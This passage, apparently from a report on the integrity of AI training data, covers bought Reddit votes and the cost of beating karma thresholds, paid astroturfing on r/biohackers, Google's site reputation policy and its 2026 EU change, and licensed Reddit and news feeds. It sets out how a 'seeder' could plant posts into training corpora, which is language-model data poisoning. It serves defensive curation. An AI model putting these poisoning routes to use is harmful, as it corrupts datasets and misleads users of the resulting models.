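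The release is presented as an independent audit. Its anonymous testers claim they bought votes for five posts and compared how fast the votes arrived and how many later disappeared. But they describe orders of 500 votes and later time the delivery of "all 50", so the test is not reliable evidence that bought votes last. The release is good evidence only of what sellers charge and how openly they work.

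Search Engine Journal has predicted that the trade in Reddit votes will collapse, as the trade in links did. Google once ranked pages largely by the links pointing to them, so people sold links. In 2012 Google's Penguin update began to discount bought links, and many sites that had relied on them never recovered. The comparison is sensible for chatbots that search the web. It is less reassuring for training data, because a dataset of Reddit scores collected in 2026 keeps the scores as they stood then, even if Reddit's filters improve later.

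### What it would cost to pass the threshold

Reddit automatically counts an author's own up-vote, so a new post starts at one and needs two more votes to reach the threshold of three. At one or two cents a vote, those cost two to four cents. Most posts may need no more than one bought vote, since the median post in the Notre Dame experiment finished at two without help.

The five-dollar minimum deposit matters more than the price of a vote, because it buys 500 votes at the lowest rate, enough to raise 250 links from one point to three. Graf and colleagues took 250 planted documents as a possible target.

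Raising the threshold wouldn't fix this, at least at the advertised prices.

| Score required | Votes to buy | Cost per post at 1 to 2 cents |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 to 4 cents |
| 100 | 99 | about $1 to $2 |
| 2,000 | 1,999 | about $20 to $40 |

The table assumes that Reddit removes no bought votes, which becomes less plausible as the orders grow. But a higher threshold hurts honest posts much more than bought ones. More than half of the posts in the experiment would have failed even a threshold of three, and only a tiny share reached 2,000. A curator who required 2,000 would discard almost everything on Reddit and still admit a post from anyone who spent 40 dollars on votes.

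The agencies' prices suggest that getting a comment accepted is harder than getting votes. A $25 brand mention costs more than 600 times as much as the votes needed to pass the old WebText rule. Some of the difference is writing, overheads and profit, and nobody has checked what the agencies deliver. The rest pays for a comment that a subreddit's members and moderators will leave alone, which votes can't secure. One agency head told Mint that his firm asks clients to spend weeks reading a subreddit before posting, and to post only when they have something useful to offer. Another firm advertises that moderators accept its accounts as legitimate members.

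When a moderator removes a post, the buyer loses whatever they spent on votes for it, because readers stop finding it and voting on it. Careful moderation is a far better filter than a vote count, but only parts of Reddit have it. Moderators are volunteers who differ in skill and available time, and anyone can start a subreddit and moderate it alone, as the believers in "awakened" chatbots did. The three-karma rule counted votes in those subreddits the same as votes in a strict science forum.

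### r/biohackers

One of the attentive communities is r/biohackers, a long-running subreddit about supplements, experimental drugs and ways to live longer. Around the end of May 2026, its moderators announced that members could discuss peptides and hormone replacement therapy only in a weekly thread, not in separate posts. These peptides are injectable compounds, ranging from approved weight-loss drugs to lightly regulated substances that people take to build muscle or slow ageing.

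In 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, the moderators explained that "companies are using us for AEO", and that there was also a general surge of interest in peptides and of AI-written posts. Jacobs reports in *Spammers are flooding Reddit with fake posts* that the moderators described posts that started real arguments among members and mentioned products as if in passing. Some of the posters were real people whom companies had paid or rewarded in other ways.

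This spam did its damage through the quality signal without needing fake votes. Members voted and commented in good faith on a question they found interesting, and their activity made the thread look valuable to a machine. A curator who removed every bought vote would still have counted the thread as good.

Everything known about the campaign comes from the moderators, who told reporters that spotting it had become a matter of "pattern recognition". They named the industries involved, but nothing published so far proves that a particular company wrote a particular post. The moderators were uneasy about this, and one worried about punishing people who meant no harm and called the risk of over-moderation "very real".

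Paid promotion is hard to distinguish from real enthusiasm in Reddit data. In *Does Reddit have an astroturfing problem?*, Vijeh looked for astroturfing, or faked grassroots enthusiasm, in 51,129 comments from six subreddits about kitchen knives. In threads where people asked what to buy, the 5% of accounts that mentioned brands most wrote 11.3% of the brand mentions, against 7.9% expected by chance. For one brand the figures were 31% and 8%. This concentration suggests a campaign, but the accounts were 4.5 years old on average and active in 66 subreddits, the same as a comparison group. They could belong to paid promoters with well-kept accounts or to people who love one maker's knives. Vijeh, who drafted the article with AI, can't publish the usernames, so nobody else can check the account histories.

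The r/biohackers rule avoids this problem because it applies to the whole topic, so moderators don't have to decide who is lying. It also restricts honest members. Someone who has a bad reaction to a peptide can no longer describe it in a separate thread, where other people might find it later. The moderators accepted this drawback because readers might inject what the posts recommended, and one asked, "how do we prevent actual physical harm?"

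Other subreddits have relied on their members' suspicion. When the jeweller Brilliant Earth advertised for a "Reddit strategy manager" whose work would also influence language models, a moderator of r/jewelry warned members that any sudden wave of praise for the company "might not be coincidental". Mint reports that Brilliant Earth eventually hired a community manager for all its social channels, who posts under the company's name. HelloFresh, which sells meal kits, also posted openly, through an employee called Katie. For several months she answered complaints and praised the chicken sausage, and sometimes received rude replies. She stopped posting in April.

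### What Reddit removes

Reddit also works against this spam at the company level. In July 2026 it announced that its automated systems had caught 25,000 spammy posts and comments a day in the first quarter, and that users saw 20% less spam as a result. Kumari's *Why AI-generated spam is becoming a bigger threat to online communities* and The Star both treat the 20% as a comparison with a year earlier. Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* compares it with the previous three months, probably by mistake. Reddit also says that it prevents 23 million views of spam and cancels nearly 2 million inauthentic votes every day.

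Reddit's members wrote 2.2 billion posts and comments in the second half of 2025, according to *Sharing our latest Transparency Report and Rule 1 Updates*, a post by ailewu, a member of Reddit's safety staff. That is about 12 million a day, so 25,000 would be roughly 0.2% of them. At the advertised one or two cents each, the 2 million votes would have cost buyers $20,000 to $40,000 a day if sellers had supplied them all. Sellers surely didn't, since people also run fake accounts for themselves, but the total suggests a busy trade.

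None of these figures measures how much Reddit misses. The company attributes the increase in detections to better tools and says spam hasn't grown much. That may be true, but detections would also rise if spam had grown. Reddit also has a financial interest in convincing advertisers and AI companies that its conversations are human. Novaknown puts Reddit's advertising revenue in the latest quarter at $847 million, out of a total of $895 million.

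Volunteer moderators accounted for more than 52% of removals between July and December 2025. The share was similar in 2024, when 404 Media reported an even split between moderators and staff. Spam made up two thirds of all takedowns then, and "content manipulation", Reddit's category for things like vote fraud, made up only 2.7%. Campaigns such as the one the r/biohackers moderators described could be counted in either category, or in neither if nobody spots them.

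Reddit has also begun asking accounts to verify that a person runs them when its systems flag them as possibly automated, according to Social Media Today's *Reddit reports more than 23M daily spam views*. Software that operates openly and within the rules gets an "[App]" label, according to PPC Land's *reddit at 21 huffman reveals 23 million spam views blocked daily*. Novaknown objects that Reddit checks only accounts it already suspects, so it never checks a convincing fake.

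Checking everyone would take away some of the anonymity that helps people ask frankly about illnesses, debts and drugs on Reddit. It would also do little against the campaign on r/biohackers, because a person whom a company pays to recommend a peptide can prove that they are a person. Reddit's checks should help most against cheap votes in bulk, which someone has to cast from a great many accounts.

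Reddit cancels fraudulent votes after people cast them, so curators should get cleaner scores by collecting them months after a post goes up rather than on the first day.

Reddit also tells marketers that the tactic will hurt them. Adam Collins, its chief communications officer, told Mint that using Reddit to "hack the results on another platform" usually ends in "unhappy results for you". Reddit gains if marketers believe this, because it would rather sell them advertisements, but the warning has some basis. The marketer whose posts ChatGPT had cited also said that Reddit had since taken some of them down, and members are likely to keep talking about a brand that gets caught for a long time.

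The threat works best on companies with a reputation to protect. Someone who plants a political claim or an idea about AI has no brand to embarrass and loses only an account when Reddit acts. Copies of the post already made by crawlers or licensed customers may keep the score it had when it was copied.

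## Google's site reputation abuse policy and its 2026 change in Europe

Reddit can delete a planted post because it runs the site, but Google can only control where the roach guide on forbes.com appears in its search results. In 2024 Google began penalizing parasite SEO under a rule against what it calls site reputation abuse. The rule lets it penalize one section of a trusted site, such as a directory or a subdomain, without penalizing the rest. After European publishers objected and the European Commission (the EU's executive) opened an investigation, Google dropped the penalty in August 2026 for people searching in the EU and three neighbouring countries.

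### What the rule forbids

Google announced the rule on 5 March 2024 and began enforcing it on 6 May, according to PPC Land (2026). A page breaks the rule only if it is third-party content and is on the host site to exploit ranking signals that the host earned mainly with its own work.

Google counts almost any outsider as a third party, including freelancers, the site's own users and white-label services, which produce material that a client publishes under its own brand. Whether content breaks the policy therefore depends almost entirely on the second condition. Freelance articles and commission links are acceptable by themselves. The examples Google added to its documentation in September 2024 were blatant cases, such as an education site with payday loan reviews and a medical site with casino rankings.

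Google enforces the rule through manual actions, which are penalties that human reviewers impose, probably because a publisher's motives and contracts aren't visible on the page. Google notifies the site's owner through Search Console, its service for people who run websites, and the owner can ask for reconsideration. When enforcement began, Google's Danny Sullivan described automatic detection as future work. In November 2024, Search Engine Land's *Google site reputation abuse policy now includes first-party involvement or oversight* reported that enforcement was still manual.

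At first, publishers had some protection if they helped produce the content. In June 2024, Search Engine Roundtable (2024) reported new Google advice that a coupon area was acceptable if the publication was actively involved in producing it. Under the same advice, white-label firms that redistributed coupons mainly to manipulate rankings violated the policy.

Google then reviewed more complicated cases, including licensing agreements and partial ownership. Forbes's deal with Forbes Marketplace was one such arrangement. On 19 November 2024, Google ruled that "no amount of first-party involvement" changes the third-party nature of such content. Google still had to find that the content's purpose was to exploit rankings, but a publisher could no longer defend a section by showing that its own editors had overseen it.

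### Why a penalty stops at the section

A manual action under this rule affects only the offending part of a site. That makes sense because Forbes's reporters earned the reputation that the roach guide used, and marking down their articles too would punish them for content that exploited their work. Limiting the penalty also requires reviewers to be able to separate the offending part from the rest. PPC Land notes that the early penalties fell mostly on coupon partnerships and sponsored material in subfolders and subdomains, whose addresses separate them from the rest of the site.

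A site owner might try to escape a penalty by moving the pages, and Google's 2024 guidance covers the main possibilities.

| What the owner does | How Google treats it |
|---|---|
| Moves the pages to another directory or subdomain of the same site | The problem remains, and Google may see an attempt to get round the rule |
| Moves them to another established site | The old host is in the clear, but the new one may now have the problem |
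| Moves them to a new domain with no reputation | Trouble is far less likely |
| Redirects the old addresses to the new ones | The problem may come back |
| Links from the old site to the new one | Acceptable if the links carry a "nofollow" mark |
| Adds a "noindex" tag, which asks search engines not to list the page | The owner must still reply to the manual action |

If a site owner keeps trying to get around the rule, Google may remove other parts of the site from its results or exclude the site from features such as Top Stories. A seller can still move the roach guide to a new domain and keep selling, but the guide has to rank without Forbes's reputation.

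Google can also remove a section's advantage without penalising it. Its automatic systems look for sections "independent or starkly different" from a site's main content and treat them as standalone sites. Such a section may lose traffic because it no longer benefits from the main site's reputation, but its pages can still rank as they would on a separate site. A manual action can push pages lower than that or remove them from the results.

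Neither measure removes a page from the web. The roach guide could disappear from Google but stay on forbes.com, where other companies' crawlers could still fetch it. It would leave future crawls only if the publisher deleted it for lack of search traffic. Forbes removed its coupon directory in May 2024, the month enforcement began, and PPC Land lists the removal among the policy's effects.

### What happened to the penalised sections

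Published accounts of the policy's effects describe large losses but give no figures. Forbes Advisor, the section that Marketplace ran, lost significant rankings in September 2024. PPC Land attributes this to enforcement, but the losses came two months before Google's ruling on publisher involvement, so an automatic separation or an ordinary ranking update could also have caused them.

The link is clearer for the events after the ruling. Search Engine Land reported that several large sites soon received manual actions and that the affected sections disappeared from Google's index.

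Enforcement reached continental Europe in January 2025. Hello Partner's *Google's parasite SEO crackdown hits Europe's coupon giants* (2025) describes newspapers' coupon pages vanishing from search results seemingly overnight, and says the newspapers' overall traffic was also falling. This is consistent with Google's claim that the rest of a site is unaffected, because losing a popular section lowers a site's total traffic even if every other page keeps its ranking. Search Engine Land's *Google sending manual actions for site reputation abuse in Germany* reports that news sites that had filled the results for a German coupon search disappeared from the top about a week after similar losses in Italy, Spain and France.

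According to PYMNTS, publishers' associations reported significant ranking declines for media outlets in France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain, and complained that Google's penalties were opaque and inconsistent.

These reports make it fairly certain that manual actions can remove a section from search results. They don't show how much money publishers lost or whether searchers got better coupon pages instead. Lofgren's traffic estimate for the Forbes directories does suggest that a large publisher had a lot to lose.

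### Forums and open platforms

The rule doesn't cover Reddit, because Google's list of acceptable practices includes comment sections and sites designed for user-generated content, such as forums. The list doesn't name Medium or LinkedIn, but members' articles there fit the same description. No manual action against any of the three under this rule is publicly known.

The definition also fits these platforms badly. A newspaper earns its reputation with its own journalism, and an outside firm then exploits that reputation. Reddit publishes little writing of its own, so a planted thread about kitchen knives benefits from the reputation of threads that other users wrote in good faith. The rule doesn't cover one user exploiting a reputation that other users built.

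Google has a separate rule on user-generated spam, which covers spammy forum posts, blog comments and accounts on hosting services. Because the rule is about whether the text is spam, it does little against posts that members find interesting, like the ones the r/biohackers moderators described. Another rule, on scaled content abuse, covers large numbers of unoriginal pages published mainly to manipulate rankings.

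Google also lets news sites publish columns and opinion pieces by outsiders, which would seem to include most Forbes contributors' work. It allows advertorials that a publication runs for its own readers, news syndicated from other publications, and the newswires' own sites. The HaiEnergy press releases on newspapers' subdomains don't fit clearly into any of these categories, and the rule might not apply to them anyway, because the campaign may not have cared whether the pages ranked in search.

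A seeder is even further from what the rule forbids. The rule covers pages put on a host mainly because of the host's ranking signals, and a seeder who wants crawlers to collect a page doesn't need it to rank. Google's general definition of spam now includes attempts to manipulate the AI-generated answers in its search results, but it doesn't mention the training of language models.

The rule can also be less clear when the operator owns the site. PPC Land describes a pattern, which Press Gazette had investigated at Clickout Media, in which an operator buys a news brand and fills it with gambling links. PPC Land thinks the rule was written to catch exactly this. But an operator that owns the site and writes its own gambling pages isn't obviously a third party, so Google might have to use one of its other spam rules.

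### The publishers' complaint

ActMeraki, a media company in Hamburg, complained to the European Commission in April 2025. According to Reuters' *Google's spam policy hit by EU antitrust complaint from German media company* (2025), the company argued that the policy penalises websites and asked for immediate action. Three European associations of newspaper and magazine publishers raised similar grievances.

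Coupon supplier Global Savings Group, which runs voucher pages for the Daily Mail, Metro and El País, also objected. Not Ltd's *Global Savings Group calls out Google for anti-competitive behaviour* reports its accusation that Google broke its own guidelines and threatened an important source of income for publishers. The company is not a neutral source, since it earns money from the same pages, but publishers did earn income from them.

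The Commission took up the complaints under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law on the conduct of the largest online platforms, and opened its investigation on 13 November 2025. Google's search engine had to comply with the DMA by 7 March 2024, two days after Google announced its site reputation abuse policy. JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025) cites Articles 6(5) and 6(12), which require a search engine to rank sites fairly and to offer businesses fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory conditions of access.

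The Commission said Google appeared to be demoting publishers' sites when they included content from commercial partners. It considered such content "a common and legitimate way" for publishers to earn money. SCL's *European Commission launches investigation into potential Digital Markets Act breach by Google* (2025) adds the concern that demotion might limit publishers' freedom to innovate and to work with outside suppliers. Storyboard18's *EU launches Google Search investigation over news media revenue concerns* reports that officials described the demoted content as essentially invisible in search results. Opening the case didn't mean the Commission had found a breach, but a breach could have led to a fine of up to 10% of Google's worldwide turnover.

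Google replied the same day through Pandu Nayak, the chief scientist for its search engine. RTÉ's *Google hit with EU investigation into its spam policy* quotes him calling the investigation misguided and without merit. He argued that a site shouldn't be able to pay for a better ranking, and that spammers would otherwise displace sites that compete with their own content. Google says many smaller creators support the rule.

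Nayak also said a German court had dismissed a similar claim and found the policy valid, reasonable and consistently applied. If so, the ruling contradicts the publishers' charge of inconsistency. But his post doesn't name the court or the law the claim relied on, so it's hard to know how relevant the ruling is to the DMA.

Google and the Commission both accept that publishers may have commercial partners but should not be free to rent out their rankings. They disagree about what Google may do to a section that ranks because of its host. If the host's reputation gives a coupon section an unfair advantage, taking away that advantage is enough to restore fair competition. Removing the section from the index goes further, and the Commission has a stronger case against that. Google can reply that independent coupon sites also depend on its search engine and are entitled to fair treatment too.

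### Lofgren's objection

Lofgren has argued that readers don't care who employs an author, and he also thinks the rule is unworkable. He asks how many layers of freelancers make a third party, and whether a company counts as a third party if the publisher owns a minority of it but controls its board. He thinks testing for an intention to manipulate rankings doesn't help, because everyone who works in search optimisation is trying to get more search traffic.

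He blames Google's ranking system for the problem. As he remembers it, in 2019 even cnn.com had to build a reputation slowly when it moved into a new subject, but now a famous site can rank for almost anything. He doesn't mind Forbes selling CBD gummies if it has to earn its ranking for them like any other site.

This would be a better test for some of the disputed pages. It would apply to Indeed's in-house career guides as well as Forbes's roach guide, and nobody would have to read a contract. It would work less well when a partner publishes on the host's own subject. Forbes has a reputation in finance, so a partner's reviews of financial products would still benefit from it, and they would differ from the reporters' work only in who wrote and checked them.

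PPC Land reports that Lofgren also criticized the Commission, accusing it of protecting the income big publishers earn from spam while ignoring Google ranking changes that had wiped out thousands of independent sites.

### The change of 30 August 2026

Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) announced on 28 August 2026 that the effects of manual actions under the rule would depend on where people were searching. The change began two days later for users in the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU's 27 members, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein.

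| | Searcher outside the EEA | Searcher inside the EEA |
|---|---|---|
| Manual action on a section | Its pages may rank lower or disappear | No effect |
| Possible consequence instead | None needed | Google may separate the section from the main domain |
| When it takes effect | When Google applies the action | "Over time", with no stated period |

The policy's effect depends on the searcher's location, not the publisher's. If reviewers acted against the roach guide, someone in Chicago might not find it, while someone in Dublin might see it on the first page. A publisher who checked rankings in only one of these cities would get a misleading picture.

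To explain separation, Google stated a principle that had long been implicit in its use of site-wide signals. It generally presumes that individual pages, including new ones, match the overall quality of the other pages on their domain. Google therefore initially judges a new guide on forbes.com by the quality of the site as a whole. This presumption is one source of host standing in search.

After separation, Google stops applying that presumption to the section. The section keeps the main site's signals for a while, and the ranking systems gradually learn to rank the two parts independently. Casino pages, for instance, then compete with other casino pages on their own merits. Google says separation may also improve one part's site-wide signals, so a newspaper's journalism could rank better once a poor coupon section no longer counts towards the paper's reputation.

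Separation isn't automatic, even for sections Google had already penalised. Google lifted the earlier manual actions for EEA users and promised not to use them as a ranking signal. It also doesn't expect publishers to add a noindex tag to pages it has penalised outside the EEA. The tag would hide those pages from Europeans too.

PPC Land describes the new treatment as the withdrawal of a subsidy. A section that ranked only because of its host may fare about the same as it did under the old treatment, while a useful one can keep some of its traffic. Publishers who sold sponsored pages on the strength of their domain's ranking have still lost part of what they sold. Nobody has yet published figures on how much traffic separated sections keep.

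Google says the presumption applies generally and mentions no exception for open platforms. If it applies to linkedin.com, a new LinkedIn article starts with whatever quality Google assigns to LinkedIn as a whole, although no editor has read it. The rule exempts sites built for user-generated content, so a human review under it wouldn't remove that advantage. Google's automatic systems might remove it if they can recognise one member's pages as a separate section of the site.

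### How reviewers decide

Google also published new guidance for its reviewers. They have to decide whether the host contributed enough input or editorial oversight for the section to count as fully integrated with the main site. Google lists four factors:

1. **Presentation:** whether the design, typography and other features of the page match the host's.
2. **Quality:** whether the page has problems that don't appear on the main site.
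3. **Authorship:** whether someone openly takes responsibility for the content, and whether there are signs that the stated author isn't the real one.
4. **Duplication:** whether the same or nearly the same content appears on several other sites.

No single factor is necessary or sufficient, and reviewers can consider other evidence.

Google calls the new guidance a clarification, but it reverses much of the company's November 2024 ruling. Its reviewers now look for editorial oversight, which Google had declared irrelevant. The guidance applies worldwide, so publishers outside Europe also gained a defence, though they still face the penalty. Google also dropped the word "abuse" from the policy's name and definition, and now describes pages as "inconsistent with" the policy.

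Three worked examples show how reviewers might apply the factors. Two of them describe content that reviewers would probably accept. One is a newspaper's coupon section that a specialist helps to run, even on separate publishing software, as long as the paper links to the section from its home page, takes editorial responsibility and helps choose the deals. The other is a freelancer's cooking articles with commission links, as long as the articles are mostly unique to that news site and the site clearly stands behind them.

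They would probably act against the third example, an article selling CBD oil on a famous business publication. The article has no named author or editor, isn't labelled as commercial, and isn't linked from any menu. A marketplace that sells the product has published the same text. The subject is similar to that of the old Forbes page on CBD gummies, though Google doesn't name Forbes.

The first two examples are sensible, but the factors mostly concern what a reader can see, which a partner can often arrange. CNN's personal finance section already had a matching navigation bar. A partner can also name an editor and use a language model to quickly write a slightly different guide for each newspaper. Search Engine Journal's *Google Updates Site Reputation Abuse Policy, Removes Penalties In EEA* suggests that the factors will help publishers avoid a penalty. The factors will also help the firms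 that rent space from those publishers.

The factors should work best against careless, large-scale placement. The HaiEnergy articles, for instance, would do badly on duplication and authorship. The invented freelancer's article in Wired would probably do well, because it had a byline and the magazine's own design.

### Repeal or adjustment

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier welcomed "the repeal of this policy" in Reuters' *Alphabet's Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026), and said Google would no longer demote press publications just for hosting third-party content. Google instead described the change as an adjustment to its enforcement, and wrote that it still feared too broad a use of the DMA would stop it from dealing with real threats to its search results.

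Google has repealed the penalty, at least for people searching in Europe, but reviewers still apply the rule to European sites, and a section that fails the review can lose the advantage it got from its host. Calling the change an "adjustment" understates it, because publishers no longer face the sanction they complained about. They also get faster appeals with fuller reasons, and eligible sites can then take a dispute to mediation. PPC Land points out that Google's announcement doesn't define which sites are eligible or name a mediator.

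The Commission had issued its first DMA fines against Google on 23 July 2026, totaling €890 million in other cases. Those fines may have made another look more likely, but talks about the spam rule had started earlier. SMARTmania's *Google tvrdí, že kvůli požadavkům Bruselu musí z hledání odstranit ceny hotelů*, a Czech report that cites Bloomberg, says Google had offered changes in May.

About two months after the change took effect, Google began emailing site owners to say that earlier manual actions no longer affected results in the EEA. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Email Notifications For Site Reputation Policy Manual Actions No Longer Impact* (2026) reports that some of the emails went to sites that no longer had a manual action.

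Google didn't say in its announcement that the investigation was over, and the Commission said it would monitor how Google applied the new policy. SMARTmania, writing after a September deadline in one of the other cases, still described the investigation as open. The Commission had aimed to finish within twelve months, by mid-November 2026, but there is no known announcement that it has closed the case.

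## Licensed platform data and the filters it meets or skips

Google ranks Reddit's threads in its search engine and also pays Reddit for a copy of them. That copy is a licensed feed, which is platform or publisher data that a developer receives under contract rather than from a public crawl. Common Crawl has relatively few Reddit pages, so a post planted on Reddit has little chance of reaching an open corpus, but a company with a Reddit contract doesn't depend on Common Crawl for that data.

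### The main deals

Google pays Reddit $60 million a year and OpenAI pays $70 million a year under agreements signed in 2024, according to TechSpot's *Reddit sues Anthropic for scraping website content without consent*. The companies haven't published the contracts, but the figures fit Reddit's accounts. Reddit's "other revenue", which includes data licensing, was $39 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *Reddit Q1 revenue jumps 69% to $663m, and shares rally 9%*. The two deals would supply about $32.5 million of that.

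Google's contract with Reddit is close to its end. IBTimes UK's *Why Reddit Stock Is Dropping* reports that in July 2026 Reddit's executives were discussing whether to renew it, because Google's AI answers may keep searchers from clicking through to Reddit. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, has called the partnerships with Google and OpenAI valuable, and both are still in effect.

News publishers have signed many more deals, and the terms vary more. Google's pilot programme for AI features in its news service includes 400 publications, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *CNN signs AI partnership with Google to license its content* (2026). CNN joined in October 2026. It also works with Meta, as do Fox News and USA Today, and Meta's chatbot uses their reporting to answer questions about the news.

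| Seller | Buyer | Reported price | Stated use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Google | $60 million a year | Google's products, including training |
| Reddit | OpenAI | $70 million a year | ChatGPT's answers and training |
| News Corp | OpenAI | More than $250 million over five years | ChatGPT's answers and improving OpenAI's products |
| The New York Times | Amazon | $20 to $25 million a year | Amazon's products, including training |
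| CNN | Google | Not disclosed | Experimental AI features |
| People Inc., a magazine publisher | Microsoft | Depends on use | Microsoft's Copilot assistant |

### Platforms that train on their own users' posts

Some platforms' owners build models themselves, so they don't need a buyer for their data. In September 2025, LinkedIn told members in Europe, Canada and Hong Kong that it would soon start training text-generating models on their profiles and public posts unless they opted out. It already did so in the United States. X, whose owner also develops the Grok models, trains on its users' posts. Since June 2025, it has forbidden its data customers to train large models on them.

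Meta ruled out any use of its users' data in the documentation for its open model Llama 3, released in 2024. A year later, it listed licensed data and public posts from Instagram and Facebook among the sources for the next generation, Llama 4. In May 2025 it also began training on public posts by adults in the EU, after a German court refused to stop it.

A seeder on one of these platforms mainly reaches the owner's models, and the owner knows more about the platform's accounts than any other curator would. LinkedIn, for example, can see when an account was opened, where its user logs in from and how many members have reported it, and it can use this information to decide which posts to train on. It isn't public how far any of the three companies does this.

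### Whether licensed text is used for training

A licence to use journalism in AI products may not cover training. CNN and Google haven't disclosed whether theirs does, according to TheWrap's *CNN Strikes Multiyear AI Content Deal With Google*. Google was testing article summaries and audio briefings in that programme, and Meta's deals are for answering questions about the news. None of these uses requires training a model on the articles.

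The evidence is stronger for Reddit. Bloomberg's *Reddit Sues Perplexity, Others Over Alleged Data Scraping* describes both of Reddit's big licences as being for training, and Google mentioned training when it announced its deal. OpenAI has also confirmed that it trains on partners' data in general. Its 2024 system card for GPT-4o, a document on the model's training and risks, lists partnership data such as paywalled content, archives and metadata among the pretraining sources. But GPT-4o's pretraining data ended in October 2023, before the Reddit deal, so the card isn't evidence that OpenAI trained the model on Reddit's feed.

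It is much less clear that licensed text skips the filters. In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI listed public web data, partner data and user data as sources and said its pipeline includes rigorous filtering. Anthropic, which develops Claude, has likewise listed non-public third-party data among its sources, and deduplication and classification among its cleaning methods. Neither company explained whether every source goes through the same steps, what thresholds it uses or how much licensed text it discards.

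A licensed feed makes some filtering steps unnecessary. The text arrives without menus or page code, so nothing gets lost in extraction. Blocklists of web addresses are pointless for a source the developer chose to buy. Deduplication is still useful because Reddit's users copy from each other and from the news. Quality scoring is useful too, and can be tuned to short, informal text that a classifier built for web pages might reject.

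OpenAI gave Wikipedia a fixed share of GPT-3's training mix, but Li and colleagues later found that adding a set of named sources to well-filtered web text lowered their models' scores. A developer that found the same with its licensed data would have a commercial reason to filter it, however much it had paid.

Developers can also select parts of a platform. Reddit's suit against Anthropic cites public statements in which the company's researchers named r/explainlikeimfive, r/changemyview and r/WritingPrompts as good samples for fine-tuning, according to LexBlog, a network of legal blogs. A post in an unselected subreddit would not benefit from that kind of selection.

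### What Reddit's customers receive

Reddit delivers bulk data through its Data API, an interface that programs use to request records. *Fakery, free-riding and the fight for SERP data* quotes an announcement in which Google described the content as "real-time" and "structured", and the structure matters to a curator. In the public version of the interface, a post's record holds its title, text, author, subreddit, time, score and proportion of up-votes. A comment's record shows which comment it answers, and a separate request returns the account's age and karma. Paying customers presumably get at least this much, although Reddit hasn't published a specification for a paid feed.

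With Reddit's licensed data feed, a curator can find out that a brand recommendation came from a two-week-old account, or that one author posted similar text in nine subreddits. A crawler that saves a Reddit page as plain text may keep none of the details that reveal this.

Reddit keeps the best evidence of bought votes and fake accounts. Its policy on public content doesn't cover private messages or browsing history, and a customer can't see which accounts share a network address. A curator who receives a score of 40 therefore has to trust that Reddit has cancelled any fraudulent votes.

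Reddit's 2024 policy bars licensees from using posts and comments that users have deleted, according to Bloomberg's *Reddit Lays Out Content Policy While Seeking More Licensing Deals* (2024). MediaPost's *Reddit Sues Anthropic For Allegedly Scraping Data To Train Chatbot* reports that licensees must connect to what the court papers call the Compliance API, which notifies them of deletions. LexBlog adds that they must then stop using the material. It is unclear what this requires of a developer whose model has already been trained on a deleted post.

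Published descriptions of this duty to delete content mention deletions by users but not removals by moderators. When a moderator removes a comment, the public interface returns a short notice instead of its text. A customer who requests the comment again can see that it was removed, but one who saved it before the removal and never checked again still has the original. If the paid feed works the same way, a peptide seller's comment could stay in a training corpus after r/biohackers moderators removed it. If an honest member deleted a reply to that seller, however, customers would be notified and would have to delete their copies.

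For a seeder, one of the most important questions about these deals is whether Reddit tells licensees about moderators' removals, since moderators make more than half of all removals. If it doesn't, that would be easy to fix, because Reddit already sends one kind of notice.

### Sponsored and partner-supplied pages

A news publisher can license only text that it has the right to license, which may keep some third-party content out of its feeds. Sports Illustrated, for instance, got its product reviews from AdVon under a licence, so its publisher would have needed AdVon's permission to license them to an AI company. A newspaper might likewise need a partner's permission to license guides that the partner wrote for a directory on its site, depending on who owned the copyright.

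Whether the content comes through a feed or a crawl could matter even more. FinancialContent hosted the HaiEnergy press releases, which never went through the newspapers' publishing systems. A feed drawn from those systems would leave them out, while a crawl of the newspapers' domains could collect them. A contributor's column or an article by an invented freelancer would come through the feed like any other story, unless the publisher marked or withheld it.

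Announcements of the deals give only hints. News Corp named the newspapers and magazines whose current and archived content OpenAI could use and excluded its other businesses. The list includes The Sun but doesn't mention its shopping section. When The New York Times announced its Amazon deal, it named its news articles, recipes and the sports site The Athletic, but not its product review site, Wirecutter. That omission may have nothing to do with sponsored text, since Wirecutter's staff write their own reviews, but it shows that a contract can cover some sections of a publisher and not others.

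Reddit users own what they write and license it to Reddit, according to the company's *Complaint* (2025) against several scraping companies. That licence covers planted posts too, so Reddit's right to pass them on doesn't depend on who paid for them. Licensing is therefore a better route into training data for someone who plants comments on Reddit than for someone who rents a directory on a newspaper's site.

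### Reddit's suits against companies without a contract

Reddit's robots.txt file bars all crawlers that the company hasn't approved, and Reddit has sued companies that it accuses of taking its posts anyway. In June 2025 it sued Anthropic in a California state court. Reddit alleges that Anthropic had trained Claude on Reddit posts since at least December 2021, and that Anthropic's bots visited Reddit more than 100,000 times after an Anthropic spokesperson said the site was on its block list.

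Anthropic moved the case to a federal court, arguing that it was a copyright dispute. Judge Trina Thompson sent it back in March 2026. Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* that her order settles which court hears the case, not who wins it. The choice of court still matters because fair use, which has helped AI companies in suits over books, is a defence to copyright claims but not to breach-of-contract claims. Some statements in the order sound like findings against Anthropic, but they rest on Reddit's allegations, which Anthropic hasn't yet had to answer on the merits.

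In October 2025 Reddit sued Perplexity, which runs an AI answer engine, and three scraping firms in a federal court in New York. Reddit alleges that the scrapers got around its defences by copying posts from Google's result pages, and that they scraped almost three billion such pages in two weeks of July 2025. It accuses Perplexity of buying this data for its answers, so the dispute is more about live search than training.

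Judge Paul Engelmayer let most of the case proceed, according to MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (31 July 2026). The surviving claims mainly allege that the defendants got around technical barriers to copyrighted material. He dismissed two state-law claims because they were essentially about copying, which federal copyright law already covers, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). In California, Judge Thompson had let claims with the same names proceed because Reddit tied them to its access rules and its promises to users. Perplexity argues that Reddit wants to control public pages it doesn't own, according to Punto Informatico's *Reddit contro Perplexity e SerpApi, la causa può proseguire*. No court has yet decided whether any of these companies did what Reddit alleges.

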